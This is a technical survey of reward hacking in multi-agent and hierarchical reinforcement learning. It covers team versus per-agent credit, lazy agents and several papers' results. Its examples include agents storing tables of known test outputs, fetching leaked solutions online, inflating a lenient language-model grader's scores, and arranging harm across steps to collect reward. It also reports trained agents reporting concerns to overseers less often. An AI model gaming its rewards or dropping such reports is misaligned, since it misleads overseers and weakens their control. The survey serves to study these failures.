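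| Simulation | Preferences | No added reward | Flat reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Deliver all supplies of one type before the next; avoid danger zones while carrying them | 0 | 12.5 | 69.2 |
| Household | Alternate apples and eggs; avoid the stool when handling eggs | 0 | 0 | 62.5 |
| Kitchen | Chop vegetables in a given order | 0 | 10.0 | 92.9 |

In the kitchen, a flat reward can express the preference, but only one of the flat rewards did so correctly. The others often failed to identify from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping. In the household, the flat rewards lowered the average score for avoiding the stool to −35.2, from −23.4 without any added reward. Thirty people also rated videos of the rescue and kitchen agents on a scale from 1 to 5. For the chopping order, the agents with separate rewards averaged 4.47 and those with flat rewards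 averaged 1.70.

The two conditions also used different prompts. The prompt for flat rewards left out the subtasks and combined all the preferences in one description. The results support the claim that a designer, or a language model acting as one, makes fewer mistakes when the reward can refer to subtasks. Qian and colleagues did not test whether a more capable agent would find ways to exploit the rewards.

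### Misspecified problems without a wrong reward

Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor (2016) claim in *Iterative Hierarchical Optimization for Misspecified Problems (IHOMP)* that hierarchy repairs misspecification, but they mean misspecification of the agent's representation rather than its reward. They call a problem misspecified if the representation cannot express any policy that performs acceptably, which can happen when the features that describe the state are inadequate. In their example, an agent has to follow an S-shaped path to a goal, but its representation allows only movement in a straight line, so no single policy reaches the goal. If the designer divides the path into five regions and the agent learns one straight-line policy for each, the five together reach it.

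Mankowitz and colleagues prove that the loss in return is at most

mη/(1 − γ)² + ε,

where m is the number of regions, η is the largest error within any region, and ε shrinks as training continues. With five regions, an error of 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the first term is 0.5. Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so the highest possible return is 10. More regions usually make η smaller, but they also raise m.

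The bound measures loss against the best policy for the given reward. If that reward is wrong, the method brings the agent closer to the best policy for the wrong reward. The method also gives no protection against multi-step hacks, because each region's policy is rewarded with the estimated value of the state where it leaves the region, which is the kind of later value that MONA withholds.

### Proxies for the parts and harm between them

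Every subtask reward is another proxy that can be wrong. Suppose one check of a whole task misses an exploit half the time, and a designer replaces it with ten independent subtask checks. If each misses an exploit 5 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 40 per cent, a small improvement. If each misses 10 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 65 per cent. Division helps here only if the checks become much more reliable as the parts become smaller. A new check can also leave its own gap, as spurious parallelism shows, because a reward for finished subtasks favours trivial ones.

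Even reliable checks on each step can miss harm that comes from combining the steps. The trivial tests in the programming task were correct, and the loan summaries did not mention nationality, so the first step passed its check in both cases. The harm came from how the second step used the result. MONA removed the training incentive to produce these combinations, but it did not add a check that would detect them. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a series of steps that each seem best to the overseer could still add up to a hack. They also concede that a model might have goals that differ from its reward and might use its current step to commit itself to a later plan.

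An ordinary hierarchy makes only the workers short-sighted. Suppose a manager in the camera environment can order a worker to push a chosen box to a chosen square. It orders one box pushed in front of the camera, the other into the hole, and then the first into the hole. Each worker carries out its order correctly and has no reason to hack. But a manager trained on the reward for the whole run receives 1.85 for this plan and 0.95 for the intended one, so it learns to give those orders. An orchestrator trained on the final result has the same incentive, even if its subagents are frozen.

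To prevent this, the designer would have to train the manager on approval too, with an overseer judging each order before seeing its results. The hierarchy makes judging easier because "push a box in front of the camera" is a single suspicious order, whereas the same plan spread over 15 moves is much harder to recognise. How much this helps depends on the size of the subtasks, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. The overseer might approve an order such as "put the boxes in the hole quickly", and a worker rewarded for each box could then block the camera while carrying it out.

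## One reward shared by the whole team

In a hierarchy, the manager and the workers often have different rewards, and several of the failures above came from that difference. A team reward removes the difference by giving every agent the same reward, so no agent can gain by lowering a teammate's. For example, a shared penalty for delay removed the conflict between the two drivers at the merge.

However, any flaw in a team reward affects every agent. Suppose each self-driving car on the ramp has its own policy and they all receive the average speed as a team reward. Every ramp car then learns to wait. If each car were instead penalised for its own commute time, the ramp cars would have a reason to merge. Conflicting rewards can therefore limit an exploit that a shared reward would encourage.

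A team reward is also noisy because it includes the results of everyone else's actions. Suppose each agent succeeds half of the time and earns the team 1 point when it does. If a policy change raises one agent's success rate to 70 per cent, the average team reward rises by 0.2, whatever the size of the team. To measure this gain with a standard error of 0.1, an agent working alone needs about 50 runs with the change and 50 without. An agent in a team of nine needs about 450 of each.

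### Lazy agents

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, described a "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns a useful policy and another then learns to do almost nothing. Exploration by the second agent interferes with the first and lowers the team reward, so training discourages it. In their example, a soccer team is rewarded for goals. The weaker player's shots have worse results on average than the stronger player's, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never gets better at it.

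In one of their test games, two agents fetch items from the far side of a map. The team earns 3 points for each item picked up and 5 for each one delivered. In one version, a single corridor connects the two sides. Suppose a skilled agent makes a round trip in 20 steps while the other agent stands aside. The team then earns 0.4 points per step. If the second agent explores the corridor and slows the first to 32 steps, the team earns 0.25 points per step. If both were skilled, it would earn 0.8. When a learner changes the second agent's policy a little at a time, the team's reward falls to 0.25 before it can reach 0.8.

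Unlike the two cars that both waited, the lazy agent in this example could do better by changing only its own policy. But it would have to switch to the skilled policy all at once, which learning algorithms rarely do.

Sunehag and colleagues also found that agents learning independently had trouble with rewards they had not caused. When a teammate out of sight delivers an item, the agent receives 5 points and its learning algorithm credits whatever it was doing at the time. Factorisation, which learns one value per agent, performed much better across their seven tasks, but the lazy agent reappeared in the version with one corridor unless the two agents shared their network weights, which lets the second agent use whatever the first one learns. Sharing weights caused difficulties in another game, where one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

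### Lazy agents in language-model teams

Agents that share weights can still become lazy if they have different roles. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, an earlier system in which one language model plays both a manager and a worker. The manager plans the solution to a maths problem and comments on progress, and the worker does the calculations. They take turns, and every turn receives the same credit for the final answer.

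During training, the worker began to return blank replies or to copy what the manager had written. In one run, the question was how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The manager accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, so it calculated 2,520 instead of the correct 1,260. The worker wrote nothing, then gave 2,520 as the final answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by hiding one of its messages from the model and checking how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. The worker's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero, while the manager's grew. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the team scored 75.0 per cent before training and 74.4 after it. Instructions not to give trivial replies raised the score only to 75.6.

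They trace part of the problem to the training algorithm, which divides each turn's update by the number of turns in the run. Suppose two runs begin the same way and both end with the correct answer, one after two turns and the other after six. The choice that led to the short run receives a weight of 1/2, and the one that led to the long run receives 1/6. Training therefore reinforces the first choice three times as strongly, although the reward is the same. Early in training, lazy runs had fewer turns, so this division favoured them when they succeeded.

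The formula used by Zhang and colleagues implies that a short failed run receives a larger penalty than a long one, because a penalty divided by two is larger than the same penalty divided by six. They claim the opposite. The division favours short runs among successes and long runs among failures, so its overall effect depends on how often lazy runs succeed.

Their method, Dr. MAMR, drops the division and adds a small bonus for influence on the next message. It also lets the worker discard its earlier replies and start again. A restart earns a bonus if hiding those replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and a penalty in the opposite cases. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of maths problems for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

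| System | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Manager and worker, prompted only | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Manager and worker, trained with ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Single agent, trained | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Manager and worker, trained with Dr. MAMR | 58.4 | 62.5 |

Zhang and colleagues also removed the changes one at a time. On olympiad problems, the smaller model scored 52.3 per cent with all of them, 47.9 with the division restored, 45.3 without the influence bonus and 50.6 without restarts. Some of the advantage over ReMA may come from extra supervised training, because the model first had to learn restarts from examples made with GPT-4o.

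The influence bonus is a new proxy, because a message can change the next message by being wrong, as the manager's miscount did. Dr. MAMR gives the bonus a tenth of the weight it gives the outcome, which limits what an agent can gain by influencing its teammate without helping.

### When free-riding is reward hacking

Laziness is usually a failure to learn, not reward hacking, because it leaves the proxy reward lower than it could be. It also differs from free-riding in economics, where someone avoids the effort of contributing and still shares the benefit. An agent that receives only the team reward incurs no individual penalty for working.

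Free-riding becomes reward hacking if idling raises the agent's reward but makes the outcome worse for the designer. Suppose an agent's work adds 6 to the team's result but uses computing worth 4, which the designer deducts from that agent's reward. The agent gains 2 by working if it receives the full team reward, but if three agents split the reward equally, it receives only 2 of the 6 and loses 2 by working. It then learns to idle, although its work would leave the team 2 better off.

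An agent can also increase a shared team reward by idling, if the reward omits what that agent would have contributed. Suppose one agent writes programs and another reviews them, and the team receives a reward of 1 when an automatic check accepts a program before a deadline. With careful reviews, some runs miss the deadline, so the check accepts 80 per cent of the programs, and 78 per cent work. If the reviewer approves everything without review, the check accepts 90 per cent, but only 60 per cent work. This policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, and a better learner would only find it sooner.

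### Success with the team reward alone

Training on a plain team reward can still work despite noise and laziness. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. They compared PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with QMix, a factorisation method, on 23 battles from the computer game StarCraft II. Each unit is an agent, and all units receive the same reward.

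In one version of PPO, each agent learned only from its own observations. Its median win rate matched or beat QMix's in 21 of the 23 battles. In a battle of six units against eight, it won 84 per cent of its games and QMix won 9 per cent. In a second version, the network that estimates future reward also received extra information about the whole battle during training. This version matched or beat QMix in all 23 battles. With the same amount of experience, it also matched or beat RODE, a method that learns roles for the agents, in 10 of 14 battles.

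The extra information mattered more in some larger teams. In a battle with 27 units on the learning side, the second version won 94 per cent of its games and the first won 70 per cent. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, both versions scored about 24 with two players. With five players, the second averaged 23.0 and the first averaged 20.8, slightly less than a simpler factorisation method. This fits the argument about noise, since a network that can predict more of the team's reward leaves less unexplained variation in each agent's feedback.

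### Avalon-M1

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) applied a team reward to language models on a much larger scale. Its model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion at a time. The model starts each task as a chief agent that plans an organisation and can hire up to eight specialists. It gives each one a role and can dismiss it later. The agents share files and a message board, and each can read everything the others have seen and written. All run on the same weights, so they differ only in their roles and what they have seen.

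The return of a run is the sum of all its agents' rewards. For most tasks, the algorithm compares 16 attempts at the same task and gives every token in an attempt the same credit. If one attempt earns 60 and the average is 50, training makes everything its nine agents wrote more likely, including the work of a specialist whose code nobody used. Useful actions turn up more often in the better attempts only when there are many attempts to compare, so Zarov and colleagues needed large batches. They started with 200 groups of 16 attempts per update and increased this to 900 groups. They doubt that the method alone would work for hundreds of agents.

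Three additions modify this reward. The first is a set of small per-token penalties on turns with malformed or failed tool calls. The second is a penalty for hiring too few specialists, which grows with each unfilled place. Like Kimi K2.5's reward for starting subagents, it encourages the model to practise working with other agents, and it applies whether or not the extra agents help. The penalty stops when the organisation reaches its allowed size, so hiring cannot earn unlimited reward. But a chief agent could avoid the penalty by hiring eight specialists and leaving them idle.

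The third addition is a deadline, which is extended from two hours to just over five during training. A run's reward is whatever it has collected by the deadline, so working in parallel increases the reward if it gets more done in that time. Zarov and colleagues therefore concentrated on tasks scored on partial progress, such as the share of software tests passed. Finishing early adds no reward. In a typical training step, between 35 and 50 per cent of runs lasted until the deadline.

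The model trained for 200 steps on 147 environments, ranging from software and science to finance and games. Its average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3 per cent before reinforcement learning to 51.8 per cent after it. This average combines runs with no specialists and runs with up to two, four and eight, so the increase shows the effect of training, not teamwork.

Zarov and colleagues compared the trained model with and without specialists. With up to eight specialists, it scored 3.6 points higher on average than alone. Its score on olympiad proofs rose from 23.8 to 39.0 per cent, but its score on a set of command-line tasks fell from 48.3 to 41.6. Most of the gain came from doing more work. A single agent required to write as much text as the model and its specialists combined achieved about four fifths of the gain, though it took about three times as long as the team. Eight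 independent attempts, with the model choosing the best, came within a point of the team's average and took nearly twice as long.

These results show that a team can learn without separate credit for each agent. The experiments did not compare the two approaches, so they do not show that separate credit would be worse. Zarov and colleagues also lacked the computing power to train a single agent for as long in the same environments.

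It is hard to judge how much laziness remained. The share of organisations in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent, and specialists offered help more often, so many of them were active. In long tasks, eight specialists wrote only about 2.3 times as much code as one. Some agents may have been idle, or they may have been testing instead of writing, or the task may have had a fixed size. A measure of influence like the one for ReMA would help distinguish these explanations.

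### Reward hacks in Avalon-M1's training

Zarov and colleagues checked the training runs for reward hacking every one to three days. They made 305 fixes in 114 collections of environment code. Many of the fixes dealt with crashes or incorrect grading. For each kind of fault that allows reward hacking, the table shows the number of environments in which they fixed it. An environment can appear in more than one row.

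| Fault | Environments |
|---|---|
| Feedback revealed the reference answer or hidden tests | 60 |
| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| A program meant to be written from scratch relied on an existing one | 15 |
| The agents could find the solution in files, project history or online | 14 |
| Faulty reward design, such as a reward that grew with tool calls | 11 |
| The submission stored known outputs instead of computing them | 2 |

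In one environment, agents had to write a C compiler. One submission contained a table of the correct results for the public test programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest submission scored 289. The environment already tested submissions on disguised copies of those programs, but the table matched all 518 of them. When the programs were rewritten more thoroughly, the table failed on 98.6 per cent of them.

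After the researchers removed solutions from the project history in a set of coding tasks, agents in 24 of 66 audited sessions fetched solutions from the internet instead. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

Almost none of these exploits needed a team. A single agent can read a leaked answer, give a constant one or store a table of results. The most likely exception is a reward that grows with the number of tool calls. Suppose each call earns 0.01 and each agent can make 200 calls before the deadline. One agent can then earn 2 for useless calls, and nine agents can earn 18. The reward is faulty even with one agent, but a larger team can collect more of it. In 24 environments, the researchers also fixed faults that arose when several agents used the same files, counters or graders at once. They list these under technical health, not reward hacking,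 but a faulty counter or grader can lead to a wrong reward.

A team might also find exploits sooner, because nine agents can try more things before a deadline and tell each other what worked. Under a team reward, an agent that discovers an exploit benefits from sharing it, and a reviewer gains nothing by objecting to it. The audit does not show whether this happened, since there was no matching single-agent training run. However, one agent worked alone in a fifth of the training runs, so a useful first test would be to compare the exploit rate in those runs with the rate in team runs.

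### Fewer reports to humans

Zarov and colleagues also tested versions of the model from different stages of training in three simulated situations. In the first, agents could take control away from a human committee or report concerns to an inspector. In the second, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack, which they could report to the team running the evaluation. In the third, engineers had to decide whether to sign a falsified safety report, and they could alert a regulator.

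The agents almost always refused to do harm, but they reported less often. None took control or joined the attack, and at every stage at least 99 per cent of the engineers refused to sign. The table gives the percentage of runs with a report in the first two situations, and the percentage of engineers who refused and also reported in the third.

| Situation | Step 50 | Steps 165–170 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
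| Taking control from humans | 100 | 7 or less | 7 or less |
| Cyberattack | 77 | 3 or less | 0 |
| Falsified safety report | 68 | 36–38 | 53 |

The fall in reporting lasted in the first two situations. In the third, reporting returned to 68 per cent at step 190 before dropping to 53 per cent, and the net change over training was not statistically significant. In the cyberattack test, from step 186 onwards, a different version of the model played the agents applying pressure, but reporting had nearly disappeared before then.

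Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the organisation, but they add that their experiments "do not isolate this cause". The deadline may also have discouraged reporting, since a report takes time that an agent could use to earn reward. Both explanations would also apply to a single agent, so only a comparison with a single agent could show whether the team reward contributed. Neither explains why reports of the falsified document recovered, because outside reports still earned no reward.

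They plan to experiment with rewarding such reports. If every report earned a bonus, agents could collect it by reporting harmless events, much as an orchestrator can collect a reward for starting useless subagents. The bonus would have to depend on whether the concern was justified, and someone outside the team would need to judge that.

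## Separate credit for each agent

A team reward also reinforces work that made no difference. Designers can instead give each agent its own reward. One option is a local reward, which counts only what that agent achieves, such as the items it delivers. A local reward has little noise, but it can lead an agent to act against its team's interests. For example, a soccer player rewarded for its own goals will shoot when it should pass. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar et al., 2017) notes that individual rewards often fail to encourage sacrifices for the greater good.

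### Alignment and learnability

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer worked out two criteria for an agent's own reward. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls a system factored if each agent's reward ranks its actions exactly as the team reward does, whatever the other agents are doing. In a factored system, an agent that raises its own reward also raises the team's.

The other criterion, learnability, measures how clearly an agent's reward reflects its own action. For two possible actions, it is the difference between their average rewards, divided by the standard deviation of the reward when the agent's action stays the same.

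A team reward is always factored, but its learnability falls as the team grows. In the earlier example where one agent's success rate rises by 0.2, the reward's standard deviation is about 0.5 for a single agent and 1.5 for a team of nine, so learnability drops from 0.4 to 0.13.

### Difference rewards

A difference reward is the team reward minus what it would have been without one agent's contribution. Let G be the team reward, z the joint action, z₋ᵢ the actions of everyone except agent i, and cᵢ a default action, such as staying at home. Then

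Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ).

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls this the "wonderful life utility" because it resembles how the team reward would change if the agent had never existed.

Difference rewards are factored. If agent i switches from action a to a′ and the others do not change, the default term is the same before and after, so

Dᵢ(a′) − Dᵢ(a) = G(z₋ᵢ, a′) − G(z₋ᵢ, a).

When the agent changes its action, the difference reward therefore changes by the same amount as the team reward. This holds for any default action, although some defaults remove more noise than others. In the team of nine, the other agents' successes cancel, leaving 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. The agent then needs no more runs to measure its improvement than it would if it worked alone.

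In this example, three agents can each stand on one of three sites, A, B or C. The team receives a reward of 1 for each site with at least one agent on it, and each agent's default is to stand on none.

| Positions of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Team reward | Difference rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | 2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| C, C, B | 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

At first, agents 1 and 2 both have a difference reward of 0, because site A would still have an agent if either one left. When agent 1 moves to C, its difference reward and the team reward both rise by 1. Agent 2's difference reward rises too, although it has not moved, because it is now the only agent on A. A local reward of 1 for standing on any site would give agent 1 no reason to move.

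The last row shows what happens if agents 1 and 2 move to C at the same time. The guarantee covers only a change by one agent at a time, so difference rewards have the same Nash equilibria as the team reward. The two cars that waited at the merge would still have no reason to merge alone.

Suppose site C is a worthless decoy, but the sensor that computes the reward counts it. Agent 1's move to C then raises the measured team reward from 2 to 3 and its difference reward from 0 to 1, while the true reward stays at 2. If the sensor counts the decoy as two sites, agent 3 can raise its difference reward from 1 to 2 by leaving B for C, which lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. The difference reward contains the sensor's full error, and because this reward is less noisy than the team reward, the agents may find the decoy sooner.

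### A new exploit over several steps

The proof covers a single decision. Over several steps, an agent's earlier actions change the state, which affects the default term. If the designer adds up a separate difference reward for each step, an agent can gain by making itself indispensable.

For example, a conveyor belt might deliver 10 items at the second step whatever the agent does then. At the first step, the agent can loosen a bolt, after which the belt delivers 5 items if the agent holds it in place and none otherwise. The agent's difference reward at the second step is 10 − 10 = 0 if the bolt is tight and 5 − 0 = 5 if it is loose. The agent therefore learns to loosen the bolt, and the team loses 5 items, even though the team reward is correct.

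The designer can prevent this by comparing whole runs. An agent that took the default action throughout would have left the bolt alone, so loosening it earns 5 − 10 = −5.

### Counterfactual baselines

A difference reward usually requires a simulator that can replay the situation with the default action. The method of Foerster and colleagues, COMA, instead trains a network called a critic to estimate the joint-action value Q(s, u), the expected future team reward after joint action u in state s. It then compares the action an agent took with the average over the actions it might have taken:

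Aᵢ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(u′ | τᵢ) Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, u′)).

The sum runs over agent i's possible actions u′, and τᵢ is what the agent has observed and done so far. The critic is needed only during training.

Suppose agents 2 and 3 stand on A and B, and agent 1 chooses A, B or C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The joint-action values for these choices are 2, 2 and 3, so their weighted average is 2.2. Subtracting this average from each value gives agent 1 a credit of −0.2 for A or B and 0.8 for C.

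The subtracted average is a baseline. As *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains, a baseline can be anything that does not depend on the agent's own action. It changes the average update by

b × Σ π(u) ∇log π(u) = b × ∇Σ π(u) = b × ∇1 = 0,

where ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy. A counterfactual baseline therefore reduces noise but doesn't change what the agents are learning to maximise. COMA also avoids the exploit with the bolt, because Q includes later team rewards and is lower for loosening it. But if the sensor counts a decoy, so does Q.

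Tumer and Wolpert had already studied a reward of this form, which they call the aristocrat utility. In one experiment, 100 agents each decided whether to include one imperfect measuring device in a set, and the goal was for the errors of the included devices to cancel. Over 200 rounds, agents with the team reward had difficulty learning, agents with the aristocrat utility did best, and a simple search performed between the two. With up to 1,000 devices, only agents with the aristocrat utility used the extra choices effectively. Agents with the difference reward and a fixed default did not, even though that reward is factored.

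Foerster and colleagues found that COMA did better on average than other methods of its type in StarCraft battles. Yu and colleagues later succeeded in StarCraft with a plain team reward, which shows that separate credit is not always necessary.

### Mixing local and team rewards

Designers can also start with local rewards and move gradually to a team reward. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is OpenAI's account of OpenAI Five, a team of five agents for the computer game Dota 2. Its developers used a weight w called team spirit:

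reward of agent i = (1 − w) × its own reward + w × the team's average reward.

They raised the weight during training, so that agents got a clear signal about their own play early on and shared more of the team's results later.

A low weight on the team's average reward discourages agents from giving up their own reward to help teammates. Suppose one of five agents can give up 2 points so that a teammate gains 5. The average rises by 0.6, but the agent's own weighted reward rises only if 0.6w > 2(1 − w), which requires a weight w above about 0.77. At a weight of 1, each agent's reward is fully aligned with the team's average, but that average still includes any errors in the individual rewards.

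### Learned local rewards

In some systems, the designer cannot write down a useful reward for each part. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) trains a local reward for each component of a system that combines language models, search tools and other programs. It calls a local reward aligned if, for any two outputs of a component, the one ranked higher leads to at least as high an expected score for the whole system. This definition is close to Tumer and Wolpert's first criterion.

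To train the local reward, Wu and colleagues run the system up to one component, sample two outputs from that component, and run the rest of the system several times with each. The local reward learns to give a higher value to the output with the higher average score. The ranking can change when other components change, so they keep updating the local reward with small batches of new comparisons.

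In the table, ranking accuracy is the percentage of pairs that the local rewards put in the right order. The other scores are percentages on each task's own measure.

| Task | Best other result | Optimas | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.9 | 24.2 | 84.9 |
| Medical questions | 67.9 | 69.1 | 65.3 |
| Biomedical search | 41.4 | 50.5 | 76.6 |
| Questions that need several facts | 44.9 | 50.5 | 72.4 |
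| Programming | 36.7 | 38.9 | 90.6 |

Wu and colleagues report that Optimas achieves an average relative improvement of 11.92 per cent over the best baseline. On two tasks, however, they compared it with a baseline that was not the best. The average improvement is about 10.6 per cent when Optimas is compared with the best other result on every task.

A learned local reward is another proxy that a component can exploit. These rewards ranked 78 per cent of pairs correctly on average, compared with 50 per cent for a language model asked to judge the outputs, but they still misranked about one pair in five. Optimas reduces the harm from these errors by accepting a change only if it also raises the whole system's score on a small validation set.

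This check cannot detect errors in the system's score. On the questions that need several facts, the local reward learned to score short outputs higher, and the optimised prompt explicitly limited the length. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the system's score, F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer and penalises extra words. If users want an explanation with the answer, the preference for short outputs is a flaw that the local reward learned from F1.

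### Removing an agent from a language-model team

In a team of language models, the designer can compute a difference reward directly by removing one agent's message and running the rest again. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) does this with two agents, one that reasons about a maths problem and one that solves it. Separate credit often improved accuracy, but the gains varied between models and sets of problems. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), rewards of this kind gave slightly worse clinical results than one shared reward.

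Removing a message can also put the remaining agents in an unfamiliar situation. A solver that has always received notes may do badly without them, even if the notes were useless, and the thinker would then get credit for the solver's dependence on them.

The other problem is noise. Suppose a solver succeeds 70 per cent of the time with notes and 60 per cent without. The average difference is 0.1, but the difference between one run with notes and one without has a standard deviation of 0.67 if the runs are independent. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) uses the same random numbers in both runs. If the notes then never turn a success into a failure, the standard deviation falls to 0.3, and a designer needs about a fifth as many runs for the same precision.

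Methods still rarely assign credit to single messages. Of the 84 works in Zhang's survey, 23 give each agent a signal, but only one explicitly estimates the counterfactual effect of a message.

### Credit under a flawed grader

Most of this work aims to make learning faster. *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored "Private" Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a 2026 Stanford course project by Park, tested whether the way a designer divides credit also affects reward hacking. Three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each with its own small set of trainable weights, solved programming problems in a group chat. They were told that the chat was private, but a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, read it along with the finished code and gave a score from 0 to 1. This grader never received the results of the tests that determined whether the code worked.

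Park compared three rules for assigning credit to agents. Under the shared reward, every agent's credit was the grader's score. Under counterfactual credit, an agent's credit was that score minus the score after resampling only that agent's contribution. Under the third rule, the grader graded each agent separately. A fourth condition had only one agent. Park trained each condition five times for 240 steps on 200 problems and tested it on 50 others. The gap is the grader's score minus the true pass rate, and the ± figures are standard errors over the five runs.

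| Condition | True pass rate | Grader's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Three agents, shared reward | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Three agents, counterfactual credit | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| Three agents, separate grades | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |

The grader was lenient, giving failing programs an average score of 0.61 and working ones 0.73. About four fifths of failing programs scored at least 0.5. Its explanation for one score of 0.8 cited the team's discussion and "peer review", although the code failed its test. Replacing one trained agent in a team with the untrained model barely changed the score, so Park found little free-riding.

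Park concludes that counterfactual credit nearly closes the gap and that separate grades widen it. The results do not support the claim about separate grades, because their gap was no larger than the shared reward's at the end of training. The results also do not show that a team exploits the grader more than one agent does, since the difference between 0.25 and 0.16 is smaller than its standard error. The advantage of counterfactual credit is clearer, with a gap 0.22 smaller than the shared reward's, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. But the experiment used only one pair of models and one type of task, and the test set was small.

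The small gap is puzzling, because counterfactual credit should be aligned with the grader's score, including its errors. With enough training, agents under this rule should learn to get grader scores as high as agents with a shared reward do, but their score ended at 0.63, compared with 0.75 under the shared reward. On the test problems, it fell from about 0.70 during the second half of training, while the pass rate stayed at 0.60.

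One possible explanation is that this version of counterfactual credit optimised the grader's score less effectively. Park's training, like Kimi K2.5's, compares each run's score with the average for its problem, which gives an advantage above or below zero. Park describes then multiplying this advantage by each agent's credit. Unlike a shared score, counterfactual credit can be negative, in which case it reverses the advantage's sign.

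| Run | Effect of the agent's contribution on the score | Credit × advantage | Training makes the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above average (+1) | Raised it by 0.2 | +0.2 | More likely |
| Above average (+1) | Lowered it by 0.2 | −0.2 | Less likely |
| Below average (−1) | Raised it by 0.2 | −0.2 | Less likely |
| Below average (−1) | Lowered it by 0.2 | +0.2 | More likely |

In below-average runs, this discourages contributions that helped and reinforces those that hurt. If the code works as described, the agents had a weaker and partly reversed incentive to score highly, and the small gap may be due to this rather than to how credit was divided. However, their pass rate on the training problems rose by 0.13, almost as much as the 0.15 under the shared reward, so they learned something useful.

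Another explanation is that Park's rule gives no credit for some ways of raising the score. When it replaces an agent's contribution, it keeps the other agents' messages fixed, including their replies to that contribution. Suppose an agent persuades its teammates to write long, confident reviews that impress the grader. The reviews appear in both versions of the chat, so the agent gets no credit for them. Keeping the messages fixed would remove the credit for good advice as well as the incentive for exploits that work through teammates, much as MONA removes the incentive for exploits that work through later steps.

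Chance may have contributed too. Of the 0.22 gap, 0.12 comes from the grader's lower score and 0.10 from the higher pass rate, and the difference in pass rate is only about 1.5 standard errors. Park also did not test the agents on the held-out problems before training, so the results don't show how much of each gap training caused.

A follow-up could distinguish these explanations by adding two conditions. In the first, counterfactual credit would replace the advantage instead of multiplying it. If this version reached a grader's score of 0.75 with a gap of 0.25, the original result was probably due to weak optimisation. In the second, the credits would still multiply the advantage, but the researcher would shuffle them between agents and runs. If the gap were still small, the way credit was divided would not be the cause. The follow-up should compare agents with equal grader's scores, not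 equal training steps, and include a test before training. Using the same random numbers in both versions of a chat would make the credits less noisy.

### Shared and separate parameters

*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) argues that sharing network weights, which was one remedy for lazy agents, also limits reward hacking. The paper's system translates a planning task from ordinary language into a formal description, and a program called a solver then searches for a plan. The reward depends on whether the solver finds one. A model can therefore earn reward by leaving out a constraint or weakening the goal, which makes the formal task easier than the real one.

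One language model plays three roles. The Actor writes the description, the Judge predicts whether the solver will succeed, and the Editor repairs descriptions that fail. The roles share about 95 per cent of the model's parameters, and about 1.7 per cent are specific to each role.

The theorem concerns a small change Δθ to the parameters, with a length of at most 1. Let J be the Actor's expected reward and C the probability that its description is correct. The hacking gain is

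(∇J − a∇C) · Δθ,

where a is a positive constant. In words, it is the rise in reward that a rise in correctness does not explain.

If the Actor has its own model with P parameters, it can change all of them without affecting the other roles, and the largest hacking gain is proportional to √P on average. With shared parameters, the theorem covers only changes that leave the Judge and Editor unaffected. If those two roles depend on every direction in the shared parameters, only the Actor's own h parameters can change, and the bound is proportional to √h. If h is 1.7 per cent of P, the bound is about 7.7 times smaller.

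The square roots come from an assumption called isotropy. Zhang and colleagues treat ∇J − a∇C as a random vector that is equally likely to point in any direction, with variance σ² for each parameter. Each parameter adds σ² to the vector's expected squared length, so its length grows with the square root of the number of parameters. But a real exploit may weaken the goal through only a few directions that the Actor can control with its own parameters, and then sharing the other parameters gives little protection.

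A greater weakness is that the theorem covers only changes that leave the other roles unaffected. Training changes the parameters the roles share, and all three roles learn from the same solver. A change that makes descriptions easier to solve but less faithful could raise both the Actor's and the Editor's rewards, and the Judge would learn to predict the solver's new successes. A flaw in the solver's feedback would encourage exactly these changes, which the theorem excludes.

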